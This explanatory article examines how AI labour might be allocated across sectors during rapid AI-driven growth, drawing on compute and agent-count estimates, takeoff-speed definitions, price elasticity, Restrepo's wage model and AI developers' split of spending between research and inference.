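# How AI labour would be allocated across sectors during rapid economic growth from advanced AI

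## What is AI labour, and how is fast growth measured?

AI labour is work that AI systems do and that would otherwise need a person. Researchers count it in human-equivalent workers or in hours. The systems run on specialised chips in data centres, and the owner of a data centre can run AI workers for a bank, a drug company, an army or its own research team. Chip time used for the bank is not available to the research team. If AI systems become able to do most of what skilled people do, decisions about how to use chip time will determine which parts of the economy gain workers first, and how many.

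These decisions also affect how fast AI and the economy change. AI workers at a bank add to output immediately if the bank has work for them, while those on a developer's research team may add almost nothing this year but make next year's AI workers better or cheaper. So a forecast of very fast growth needs a definition of "very fast" and an assumption about who employs the AI.

### Why compute sets the size of the workforce

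A human workforce grows only as fast as people grow up, retrain or migrate. An AI workforce is limited by compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, because a company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its chips have room for. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a 2025 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, treats this as the core of the argument for explosive growth. Companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, which is impossible for the human population. If a shortage of labour is what holds growth back, adding digital workers at that rate should speed it up a great deal. Global AI computing capacity has grown even faster than that, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

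The amount of AI labour a given stock of chips can supply depends on how much compute each AI worker needs. *Counting AGIs* considers two extremes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. If each copy needs an enormous amount of compute, only a few can run, and the world just after AGI would look much like the world before it. If each copy needs little compute, a very large number can run. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect close to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

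Developers divide their compute between inference and R&D. Inference means running a finished model to do work, either for customers or inside the company that made it. R&D compute goes to experiments, generating training data and training new models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. AI agents working for a bank need only inference, while those doing AI research need inference to read, think and write code, and R&D compute to run their experiments. A developer that moves agents from customers to its own research team therefore also needs chips for their experiments.

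The number of AI workers can also grow faster than compute. A chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents it can run, because inference also depends on memory and on the links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore presents an index that includes both. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, uses this index and reports that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

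### Epoch AI's estimate of the agent population

In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of how many AI agents the world's chips could run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI Codex, products that write software with little supervision. Li and Bye (2026) summarise the three-step method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*.

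The first step is to estimate how many AI chips the supply of memory allows. An advanced AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and specialised packaging that joins them. Epoch AI found in a separate supply-chain analysis that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of both the memory and the packaging in 2025, measured by value. Since a chip cannot work without its memory, memory shipments limit chip production. Epoch calculated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be equipped with the memory shipments projected for 2025 through 2027.

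Next, Epoch multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents that each can run, which depends heavily on both the hardware and the model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, compares hardware by replaying real coding sessions and counting how many a system can serve at once without becoming too slow. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 concurrent agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates 33 to 171 million concurrent agents if they all use frontier models, the most capable ones available. The total varies much more with the choice of model than that range suggests. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million agents for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

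The last step converts the number of agents into an equivalent number of full-time workers. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so an agent that runs nonstop supplies the hours of 4.2 employees. The frontier-model agents would supply the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time workers, and the DeepSeek agents those of about 8 billion. For comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers.

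These are upper limits on supply. Li and Bye note that slow data centre construction could delay the hardware. The calculation also assumes that every agent works every hour of the week, and it leaves no chips for training or experiments. If, as an illustration, a fifth of the compute ran agents for paying customers, those customers would get as many hours of work as 28 to 140 million workers provide. That is still a very large workforce, but no longer clearly larger than the American one.

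An hour of an agent's time also does not equal an hour of a person's. Agents can work much faster than people, as Li and Bye point out, but the quality of their work varies. There may also be some tasks they cannot do at any speed. When Epoch AI made a similar count for OpenAI in 2025, people could still do many tasks that AI could not do with any amount of inference compute.

Epoch AI's 2025 calculation for OpenAI shows how much estimates of AI labour depend on the method used to convert machine activity into human work. It put OpenAI's production at about 19 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the short chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. A person thinks at around 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and at that rate OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person one hour, from a study by the evaluation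 group METR, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A third approach, which divides OpenAI's compute by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, gives about 100,000. The 2026 estimate avoids this problem by counting hours, but it doesn't measure how much an agent gets done in an hour.

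Differences in speed also complicate counting AI workers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Those copies would do as many hours of thinking as 50 million copies running at human speed. Either workforce could handle customers' emails, but the million fast copies would finish a research project much sooner if each step had to wait for the one before it.

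Li and Bye call demand the key uncertainty. They calculate that if 20% of the compute earned money at current prices, the agents in their main estimate would bring in between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers keep up their recent fivefold annual growth, their revenues will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. So either demand will grow even faster than it has, or prices will fall, or some of the agents will go unused. A fall in prices seems very likely. Stewart cites David Roodman and Luke Emberson's finding that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or 13-fold a year. It is much harder to know how many more agents people would hire at lower prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* similarly argues that the supply of tokens is fairly easy to estimate from the chips, while demand depends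 on how capable AI becomes and how quickly people adopt it.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Economists describe growth by a rate or by a doubling time, the time in which a quantity doubles at its current rate. If output grows continuously at a rate *g*, then after *t* years it is *e*^(*gt*) times its original size. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

doubling time = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.693 / *g*

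At a continuous growth rate of 3% a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, output doubles in about 23 years, compared with about 2.3 years at 30%. Official statistics usually give the increase over a whole year instead of the continuous rate. The difference is trivial at 3% but large at the rates in forecasts of explosive growth.

| Continuous growth rate | Increase over a full year | Doubling time |
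|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 23 years |
| 17.3% | 19% | 4 years |
| 30% | 35% | 2.3 years |
| 69.3% | 100% | 1 year |

By the same formula, a 3.3-fold annual increase in the world's AI computing capacity is a continuous rate of about 119%, or a doubling time of seven months. If both trends held, this capacity would double about forty times while the economy doubled once. They probably will not hold for that long. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, and the total stock cannot keep growing faster than new sales indefinitely.

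World output is an imperfect measure of growth because statistics may miss some of what AI adds. Epoch AI estimates that official figures have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that Nvidia generates in the US, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. An error of 2 points would be serious when growth is 3%, but would hardly matter when distinguishing 20% growth from 100%.

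### Takeoff speed and Christiano's test

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level work to far greater ability or economic effect. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are usually vague.

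In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test that needs only figures for world output. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. The four years must end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise, a takeoff would count as slow even if output stood still for three years and then doubled in the fourth, because output would also have doubled over the four years.

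The four-year doubling in a "slow" takeoff requires growth of about 19% a year, some six times the present rate. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because someone usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology first, and a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already transform the economy. AI that could produce growth of, say, 50% a year would then arrive some years before AI that could produce 100%. In a shorter post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano described the disagreement as being about whether weaker systems will radically change the world before powerful AGI exists. Christiano thinks they will, while people who expect a fast takeoff think something will keep those systems from being very useful.

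*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses simple arithmetic to show that even a slow takeoff could feel abrupt. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that AI output triples every year while human output, for simplicity, stays at 1. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 0.01, so the total had grown from 1.01 to 2 over those four years. With a little ordinary human growth added, this is just over a doubling, and the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would take the total from 1.5 to 3. Output would have risen by only about half in the previous four years, and the takeoff would be fast.

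In this simple model, the dividing line is a tripling of AI output each year. Li measured one growth rate below that line, 2.6-fold a year for compute, and one above it, 4.6-fold a year for the capacity to run agents. But neither is a growth rate of output. Output would grow as fast as capacity only if each new agent did work as valuable as the last one's, and if shortages of things AI cannot supply did not limit production.

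Christiano's test measures AI's effect on the economy, which can change at a different speed from AI's capabilities. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed, how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, from impact takeoff speed, how quickly its effect on the world increases. A report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defines takeoff speed by capabilities, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Under this definition, a task counts once AI could automate it, even if hardly anyone uses AI for it yet.

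The allocation of AI labour can make these two measures diverge. If a developer gave nearly all its agents to its own researchers for two years, its AI might improve very quickly while world output barely changed. If it then released the results all at once, the first one-year doubling of output could come with no four-year doubling before it. If it instead rented the same agents to banks, insurers and hospitals, output would rise earlier and the AI would probably improve more slowly at first. How much more slowly is uncertain, because customers' payments would also help buy chips. The slides describe a loop of this kind, in which better AI automates more tasks, the economic gains attract investment, and the investment pays for better AI.

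## How would economic incentives divide AI workers among uses?

To earn as much as possible, an owner of AI chips has to compare what one more chip would earn in each use. Suppose the last chip working for a bank earns $10,000 a year and the last one working for an insurer earns $14,000. Moving a chip from the bank to the insurer adds about $4,000 to the owner's income. Each further move adds less, because the bank gives up more valuable work and the insurer's extra chips do less valuable work. The owner stops gaining from moves once the last chip earns the same at both.

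The same reasoning works for any number of uses. If *cᵢ* chips in use *i* earn *Rᵢ*(*cᵢ*) a year, the owner chooses the division that makes total earnings as large as possible with the chips available. At the best division,

*R*₁′(*c*₁) = *R*₂′(*c*₂) = … = *λ*

for every use that gets any chips. Each *R*′ is a marginal product in dollars, meaning the extra earnings from one more chip in that use, and *λ* is what one more chip would add to the owner's total. If even the first chip in some use would earn less than *λ*, that use gets none. The rule assumes that extra chips in a use eventually earn less than earlier ones. If they earned more, the owner would do best to put every chip into a single use.

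No one has to work out this division for the whole economy, because each customer who rents chips keeps renting until another chip would be worth less than the rent. The rent therefore serves as *λ*, and it rises when people find better uses for chips. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that an H100 cost more to rent than three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. He attributed this to smarter models making each chip more valuable, so that anyone who uses one for a minor task gives up more.

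Research is harder to compare with other uses because it pays off later. In another invented example, a chip could earn $50,000 this year serving customers, or add $80,000 to its owner's income in three years by doing research. At an interest rate of 10%, the $80,000 is worth about $60,000 today, so research is the more profitable use, but at 20% it is worth about $46,000 and serving customers is more profitable. The interest rate can therefore change how many AI workers do research even if nothing about the research changes.

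### Why averages and total wages can mislead

The next AI worker should go wherever it would add the most value, which may not be the field where AI workers are most valuable on average. Imagine a hospital where the first few hundred AI workers find cancers that doctors miss, while the last few only proofread letters. The average worker might be worth $300,000 a year and the last one $10,000. If an insurer's last AI worker is worth $15,000 a year, the next one should go to the insurer, even if the insurer's average worker is worth far less than the hospital's.

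When compute is scarce, the allocation of AI workers also depends on how much compute each job needs. Suppose AI needs ten chips to do the work of a lawyer who earns $200,000 a year, and one chip to do the work of a clerk who earns $50,000. Replacing the lawyer saves $20,000 in wages per chip, while replacing the clerk saves $50,000. If a chip rents for $30,000 a year, an employer will replace the clerk and keep the lawyer, although AI could do both jobs. If the rent falls below $20,000, the employer will replace the lawyer too. This is an example of comparative advantage, because even if AI is better than people at everything, its owners gain most by using it where it saves the most per chip.

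Forecasters often use the total wages in a field to estimate how many AI workers it would employ. This is a reasonable start, since total wages measure how much employers already pay for that kind of work. However, it leaves out the compute each job needs, the rules and preferences that keep some jobs for people, and how much more work employers would buy at a lower price. For example, total wages in AI research are small partly because few people can do it. A developer that could hire a hundred times as many good researchers, at a tenth of the cost, might do so, whereas an insurer has a limited number of claims to process.

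### An example with five fields

The effect of a price fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If a field's elasticity *ε* is the same at every price, its demand is

*Q* = *Q*₀ × (*P*₀ / *P*)^*ε*

where *Q*₀ is demand at the starting price *P*₀. The table applies this formula to five fields when the price of a year's work by an AI worker falls from $50,000 to $5,000. All the starting demands and elasticities are invented.

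| Field | Elasticity | Demand at $50,000 (millions) | Demand at $5,000 (millions) | Share at $50,000 | Share at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 1.5 | 60 | 1,897 | 80% | 86% |
| AI research | 2 | 2 | 200 | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Finance | 1 | 5 | 50 | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Biomedicine | 0.5 | 3 | 9.5 | 4% | 0.4% |
| Defence and cybersecurity | 1 | 5 | 50 | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Total | | 75 | 2,207 | 100% | 100% |

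Every field employs more AI workers after the price falls tenfold. Biomedicine employs about three times as many, but total demand grows 29-fold, so its share drops to about a tenth of what it was. A field needs a price elasticity of demand of about 1.47 to keep its share. AI research has the highest elasticity and more than triples its share, but office work starts out thirty times larger than AI research and gains far more workers. If the price fell tenfold again, to $500, AI research would have about 25% of the workers and office work 74%.

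In each field, the last worker is worth $50,000 before the price falls and $5,000 afterwards, as the equal-return rule requires. But if biomedicine lost half of its original 3 million AI workers, its last remaining worker would be worth $200,000 a year, compared with only about $79,000 if office work lost half of its 60 million. Biomedicine's share shrinks because it needs few additional workers, even though the ones it already has may be extremely valuable.

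In reality, the price would depend on how many AI workers the world's chips can run. Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models implies a supply of labour equal to the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time workers. With the invented demand above, employers would hire all of them at about $32,000 each if there were 140 million, or about $11,000 each if there were 700 million. Running the 2.2 billion workers in the table would therefore take much more hardware, or models that need much less hardware per worker.

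The real elasticities are mostly unknown, and Imas said in the interview with Patel that economists have no good data on them. Patel and Imas noted that the use of some goods, such as insulin and food, rises little when they get cheaper. Patel contrasted these with software, which people seem to keep wanting more of. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated short-run elasticities just above one for language models and found that demand varies widely between applications. At an elasticity of one, customers spend the same total amount after a price cut, so the results give little support for large short-run increases in spending. Customers may respond more over several years, as they redesign their work around AI.

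When a single company cuts its prices, the growth in its sales can overstate how much total demand would grow if every company did the same. After OpenAI discounted its Terra and Luna models in the summer of 2026, daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and of Luna 13.8-fold on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. But most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other developers. If all developers cut their prices together, they could not win customers from each other this way, so total use would rise much less.

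### Will AI labour be cheap or expensive?

In the five-field example, a tenfold fall in price changes the allocation a great deal. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) describes two traditional economic principles that give conflicting answers about whether the price would fall at all, though both have plenty of historical evidence.

One argument that the price of AI labour would stay high is that there is no fixed amount of work to do. When a population grows, wages may fall for a while, but people find new productive things to do and labour stays valuable. If AI can do everything skilled and ambitious people can, including starting companies, it should also find new work for itself, so demand for AI labour would keep growing.

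The other principle is that manufactured goods get cheaper as companies make more of them. Higher demand for socks may raise their price for a few weeks, until factories expand. AI labour comes from chips, electricity and robots, which companies can make more of, so its price should fall. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI would probably cost well under $0.10 an hour to run, or less than $200 for a 2,000-hour working year.

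These principles contradict each other only if one of the two processes is much faster than the other. Companies can make large profits by building more chips and robots when the price of AI labour is high, and AI entrepreneurs can do so by finding new work for AI when it is low. Byrnes argues that supply and demand would both keep growing, with the price at any time depending on which is growing faster. The result would be sustained growth of far more than 100% a year, which conflicts with a third principle, that economies never grow that fast. Byrnes concludes that economists have to give up at least one of the three. The argument assumes free markets, the rule of law and AI that doesn't take over, assumptions Byrnes considers very doubtful.

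The allocation of AI labour depends heavily on its price. At a high price, employers use AI workers only where each one brings in a lot of money, and people keep many jobs that AI could do. At a low price, AI workers spread to tasks worth a few hundred dollars a year, and the fields that can always use more of them gain the largest share. At $200 a year, about a third of the AI workers in the five-field example would do AI research. This is not a forecast, since no one knows whether a field's elasticity would stay the same over a 250-fold fall in price.

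A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that AI labour would trade in many separate markets. New uses might grow faster than supply in one market and more slowly in another, so an average price could hide most of the changes. Prices in 2026 fit this objection. The software developer Simon Willison lists Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, while Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models, both more capable, to double on 1 December.

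The price of chips can also move differently from the price of the work they do. The investor Tomasz Tunguz cites a statement by Amazon's chief executive that the company would spend $220 billion in 2026 and still not have enough capacity to meet demand. Yet Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in a later version of their paper, find that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. That price can fall even while capacity is short because developers keep getting more work out of each chip. OpenAI reports that its model Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs on its chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. So far, supply has grown faster than demand for any fixed kind of AI work, while new and more demanding uses have kept chips expensive.

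### Restrepo's model of wages and compute

The lawyer and the clerk kept their jobs as long as the chips that could replace them earned more elsewhere. Restrepo (*We Won't be Missed*, 2025) extends this reasoning to a whole economy and asks what happens to wages as compute becomes abundant. In the model, people or computers can do each kind of work, and *α* units of compute do as much of it as one person. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work at some finite *α*, and that compute keeps growing without limit. Competition moves people and compute to wherever they add most to output, and each earns its marginal product.

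The outcome depends on whether a kind of work is essential for growth. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck when output can grow without limit only if the amount of that work, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. Likely examples include producing energy, growing food, science and national security. This definition includes essential work that AI has already taken over, whereas people often use "bottleneck" only for things that AI fails to speed up. Restrepo calls other work "accessory" in the July 2025 draft and "supplementary" in the later version. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of this work, and its price need not rise much. Restrepo's suggested examples are crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

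Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. If people alone did some bottleneck job, the amount done would stay fixed while everything made with compute kept growing. Eventually, a little more of that job would be valuable enough to justify moving compute into it. This differs from simple models of trade, in which countries specialise in different goods. Accessory work can stay with people because the value of doing a little more of it never has to rise that far.

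At that point, an hour of human work is worth as much as the compute it saves. If one more unit of compute adds *A* to output, a worker whose job would take *α* units to automate adds *Aα* and earns that much. Suppose the chips that could replace an accountant would earn $8,000 a year elsewhere. No employer would pay the accountant more than $8,000, since using the chips would be cheaper. If the wage were lower, employers would compete for accountants to free up chips, which would push the wage back up. People earn the most in whichever of their possible jobs would take the most compute to automate. Accessory work pays less than it would cost to automate, since otherwise employers would have automated it.

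Total output in the long run is then approximately *A* times the sum of all compute and all people, with each person counted as the compute needed to replace them. Compute keeps growing and the number of people does not, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo argues that workers would still earn at least as much in total as they do today, because as a group they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, and competition would keep their total pay from falling below what they could earn there.

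This argument holds only if compute and human skill are the sole scarce inputs. Byrnes expects that, if AI labour is cheap enough, people with no income besides wages could not afford to eat. Much of this disagreement is about land and energy. If workers in the zone without AI needed farmland that data centres or robot factories could use more profitably, they might not be able to afford it. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined income from work and land would rise in any case. However, a rise in combined income would not necessarily help workers who own no land.

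The five-field example keeps each field's demand curve fixed, but in Restrepo's model, demand for bottleneck work at any given price rises as the economy grows. If biomedicine or defence is a bottleneck, its share of AI workers might therefore shrink less than the table suggests. An economy could also employ very few AI workers even in accessory jobs they could do well, because the same compute would add more elsewhere.

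How suddenly automation affects workers depends on whether compute or better algorithms are in short supply. If compute is scarce, employers first automate the tasks that need the least of it, and people move gradually to other tasks. Total wages rise during this shift, although some workers can lose income for a time. If compute is plentiful but better algorithms are needed, employers automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Workers' pay then drops suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last of their tasks. Chips are expensive in 2026, which suggests that compute is at least part of what limits automation.

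### What stays scarce

Restrepo treats the human touch as something that enough compute could replace. For example, a very capable AI therapist that never gets tired might be worth more to a patient than a human one. Imas, who directs research on AGI economics at Google DeepMind, is less sure. Imas told Patel that people may keep paying extra for some goods and services partly because a person provides them, and calls these the relational sector. It would include some medical work as well as ballet and live music. A medical practice could automate insurance forms and calls to drug companies, but patients might still pay more to hear a diagnosis from a doctor.

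Imas and colleagues tested this preference by asking people to pay real money for an art print. People offered much more for a one-of-a-kind print if a person had made it than if AI had. When the researchers said there were 500 copies, offers for the human-made print fell a lot, but offers for the AI-made one did not change. Imas interprets this as evidence that buyers value a connection with the artist. An art print is an unusual product, though, and the experiment did not measure how much people would pay for a human accountant.

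If the relational sector is large, some of the money people save by using AI will go to services performed by humans, and demand for AI workers will be lower. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is possible but expects new products to absorb most of the money. Trammell imagines someone in medieval Mongolia trying to forecast spending in an age of machines. Knowing only horses, yogurt and yurts, this person might predict that people would soon have enough of them and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

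The value of an additional chip also depends on whether people keep finding new uses for AI. Trammell describes Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing, as the value of a computation halving every 18 months because people run out of good uses for it. In the past, computing became so much cheaper that its share of the economy fell even though the number of transistors grew greatly. Higher rents for H100 chips suggest that AI has interrupted this pattern, at least for now. If new uses keep appearing, compute will stay valuable and many AI workers will develop and make new products. If people run out of things they want from AI, an extra AI worker will be worth little in any field.

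Who owns the wealth also affects what AI workers do, because only people who can pay contribute to market demand. Trammell points out that someone who always wants more of what machines can make has a reason to save more than someone who soon has enough. Over time, such savers could come to own most of the wealth, and AI workers would then mainly serve their projects. Imas replies that rich people have usually wanted status and admiration too, and have ended up spending much of their money.

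People may also run short of time to check what AI does. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, which makes verification the main limit on growth. This would favour jobs whose results are easy to check. Suppose an AI worker costs $50,000 in compute and $10,000 in human checking. If compute becomes ten times cheaper and checking does not, the total cost falls by 75%, from $60,000 to $15,000. In a field where checking costs $100,000, the total would fall by only 30%, from $150,000 to $105,000.

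### When the rule fails

Even owners who follow the equal-return rule perfectly consider only the returns they receive themselves. An AI worker developing a vaccine might earn its owner $5,000 and provide another $20,000 in benefits to people who never pay for them, which economists call a spillover. The owner would move the worker to an office job that paid $6,000, even though the world as a whole would lose.

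Science has large spillovers, and Restrepo's model gives an idea of how much compute it should get. Each discovery makes all production more efficient, but discoveries become harder to make as knowledge grows, at a rate that depends on a number *β*. If compute grows at a rate *g*, the share of it that science should receive in the long run is

*g* / [*βρ* + (1 + *β*)*γg*]

where *ρ* measures how much less people care about the future than the present, and *γ* how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. As an illustration, let *g* be 30%, *β* 2, *ρ* 2% and *γ* 1. Science should then get about 32% of compute, or 16% if *γ* is 2. Output would grow by 45% a year, compared with 30% if all compute went to production and 15% if it all went to science. A company that owned 1% of the world's compute would receive only a small part of the benefit from its discoveries, unless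 it could patent them or keep them secret, so it would probably spend much less on science. The formula treats the growth of compute as given, and therefore leaves out AI research that improves chips.

Market power can also distort the allocation, because a company with no competitors would supply fewer AI workers in order to charge more for them. If each cost $5,000 to run, the most profitable price would be *ε*/(*ε* − 1) times that cost, or $10,000 in AI research and $15,000 in office work with the invented elasticities above. Office work would then employ about 365 million AI workers instead of 1.9 billion, and AI research 50 million instead of 200 million. In biomedicine, with an elasticity of 0.5, the company would earn more with each price increase until customers began to respond more strongly. A monopoly could therefore keep AI workers out of a field because customers there needed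 them badly enough to pay much higher prices.

AI developers faced competition in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two models three weeks after releasing them, thanks to efficiency gains and while cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on American developers. However, Demirer and colleagues find that models with openly available weights cost about 90% less than closed models of comparable ability. Customers who still choose closed models may be paying for reliability or for qualities that tests miss, but the price gap is also consistent with developers having some market power.

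The rule also fails when rivals compete for a fixed prize, since each can profit from adding AI workers whose efforts cancel out the other side's. Regulation can have the opposite effect and leave a field with too few AI workers. If the law allows only licensed people to do a job, an extra AI worker there might be worth far more than one in an ordinary office, but owners can't move one there. Imas mentions lawyers, whose clients also pay for someone to take responsibility if the advice is wrong. Some of these rules may protect people from harm that isn't reflected in market prices. Trammell expects the rules to be temporary, because institutions run by AI would eventually outcompete the rest. That could take decades, though, and the first few years of rapid growth would largely be governed by the licensing rules in force when it starts.

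## Where do AI computing power and AI use go today?

Developers already divide their chips between research and serving customers, and cloud companies rent chips to whoever will pay for them. Company accounts, data centre records and business surveys partly show where computing power and AI use go. These sources count dollars, chips or firms rather than measuring AI labour directly, and a use of AI that looks large by one measure can look small by another.

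### Research and customers inside developers

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including training, or 74% of its total compute spending. The estimate is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure spread the cost over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it. This assumption matters little, since R&D's share would be 69% if the $1 billion were the full cost and 77% if OpenAI had spread the cost over three years. The source is a bigger problem, because the documents date from September 2024 and so include projections for the last months of the year, and they probably leave out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

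By 2025, OpenAI was dividing its cloud compute spending about evenly between R&D and inference. The total had reached a reported $16.3 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), or roughly $8 billion for each. Inference spending had more than quadrupled in a year, while R&D spending had grown by about 60%, so research received a smaller share of the compute but more in total. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The essay *why compute might get 10x more expensive* guesses that inference now takes half of OpenAI's compute or more, and says developers would rather keep the chips for training better models.

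Anthropic seems to have moved in the other direction. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The inference figure is based on a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue, or $2.7 billion. Some of that money may have paid for things other than chips, in which case inference spending was lower.

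Better figures came out in October 2026 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion and its revenue was $16.286 billion. Most of the compute went to R&D and less than a third served customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

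| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under $3 billion | more than half |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
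| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese developers, and their figures come from the documents they published before selling shares in Hong Kong. A developer may have a high R&D share because it has few customers to serve, rather than because it has chosen research over customers. Z.ai, for example, had only $27 million of revenue in the period shown.

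The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic is also less exact than it looks in the table, because the two companies account for cloud sales differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays for the chips that run them. OpenAI did not pay for the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks those chips may have provided up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Including that much would raise OpenAI's inference share in 2025 from about 50% to 60% and widen the gap with Anthropic.

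The Anthropic figures for 2026 are unaudited, and the share that served customers is an estimate. The $8.945 billion covers infrastructure as well as compute. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that Anthropic did not report how many tokens its models processed for customers, what a token cost, or how much of the capacity it had ordered was in use. Without these figures, outsiders can't calculate how much AI work the money bought.

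If inference cost Anthropic less than $3 billion, customers paid it more than $5 for every dollar it spent on computing power to serve them. This is an average, though, and doesn't show how much revenue came from the last chip used to serve customers.

Anthropic's purchases in the following quarter are better evidence of what the last chip is worth. Its compute costs rose from 48% to 58% of revenue, reaching $9.9 billion, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). About half of this went on short-term deals that cost "significantly more" than Anthropic's multi-year contracts. A company that pays extra to get chips quickly presumably expects even the last of them to be worth the higher price, whether it uses them to serve customers or do research. The higher price also means that spending grew faster than compute. If the short-term chips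 cost 50% more, for example, the roughly $5 billion spent on them bought as much compute as $3.3 billion would have under the multi-year contracts.

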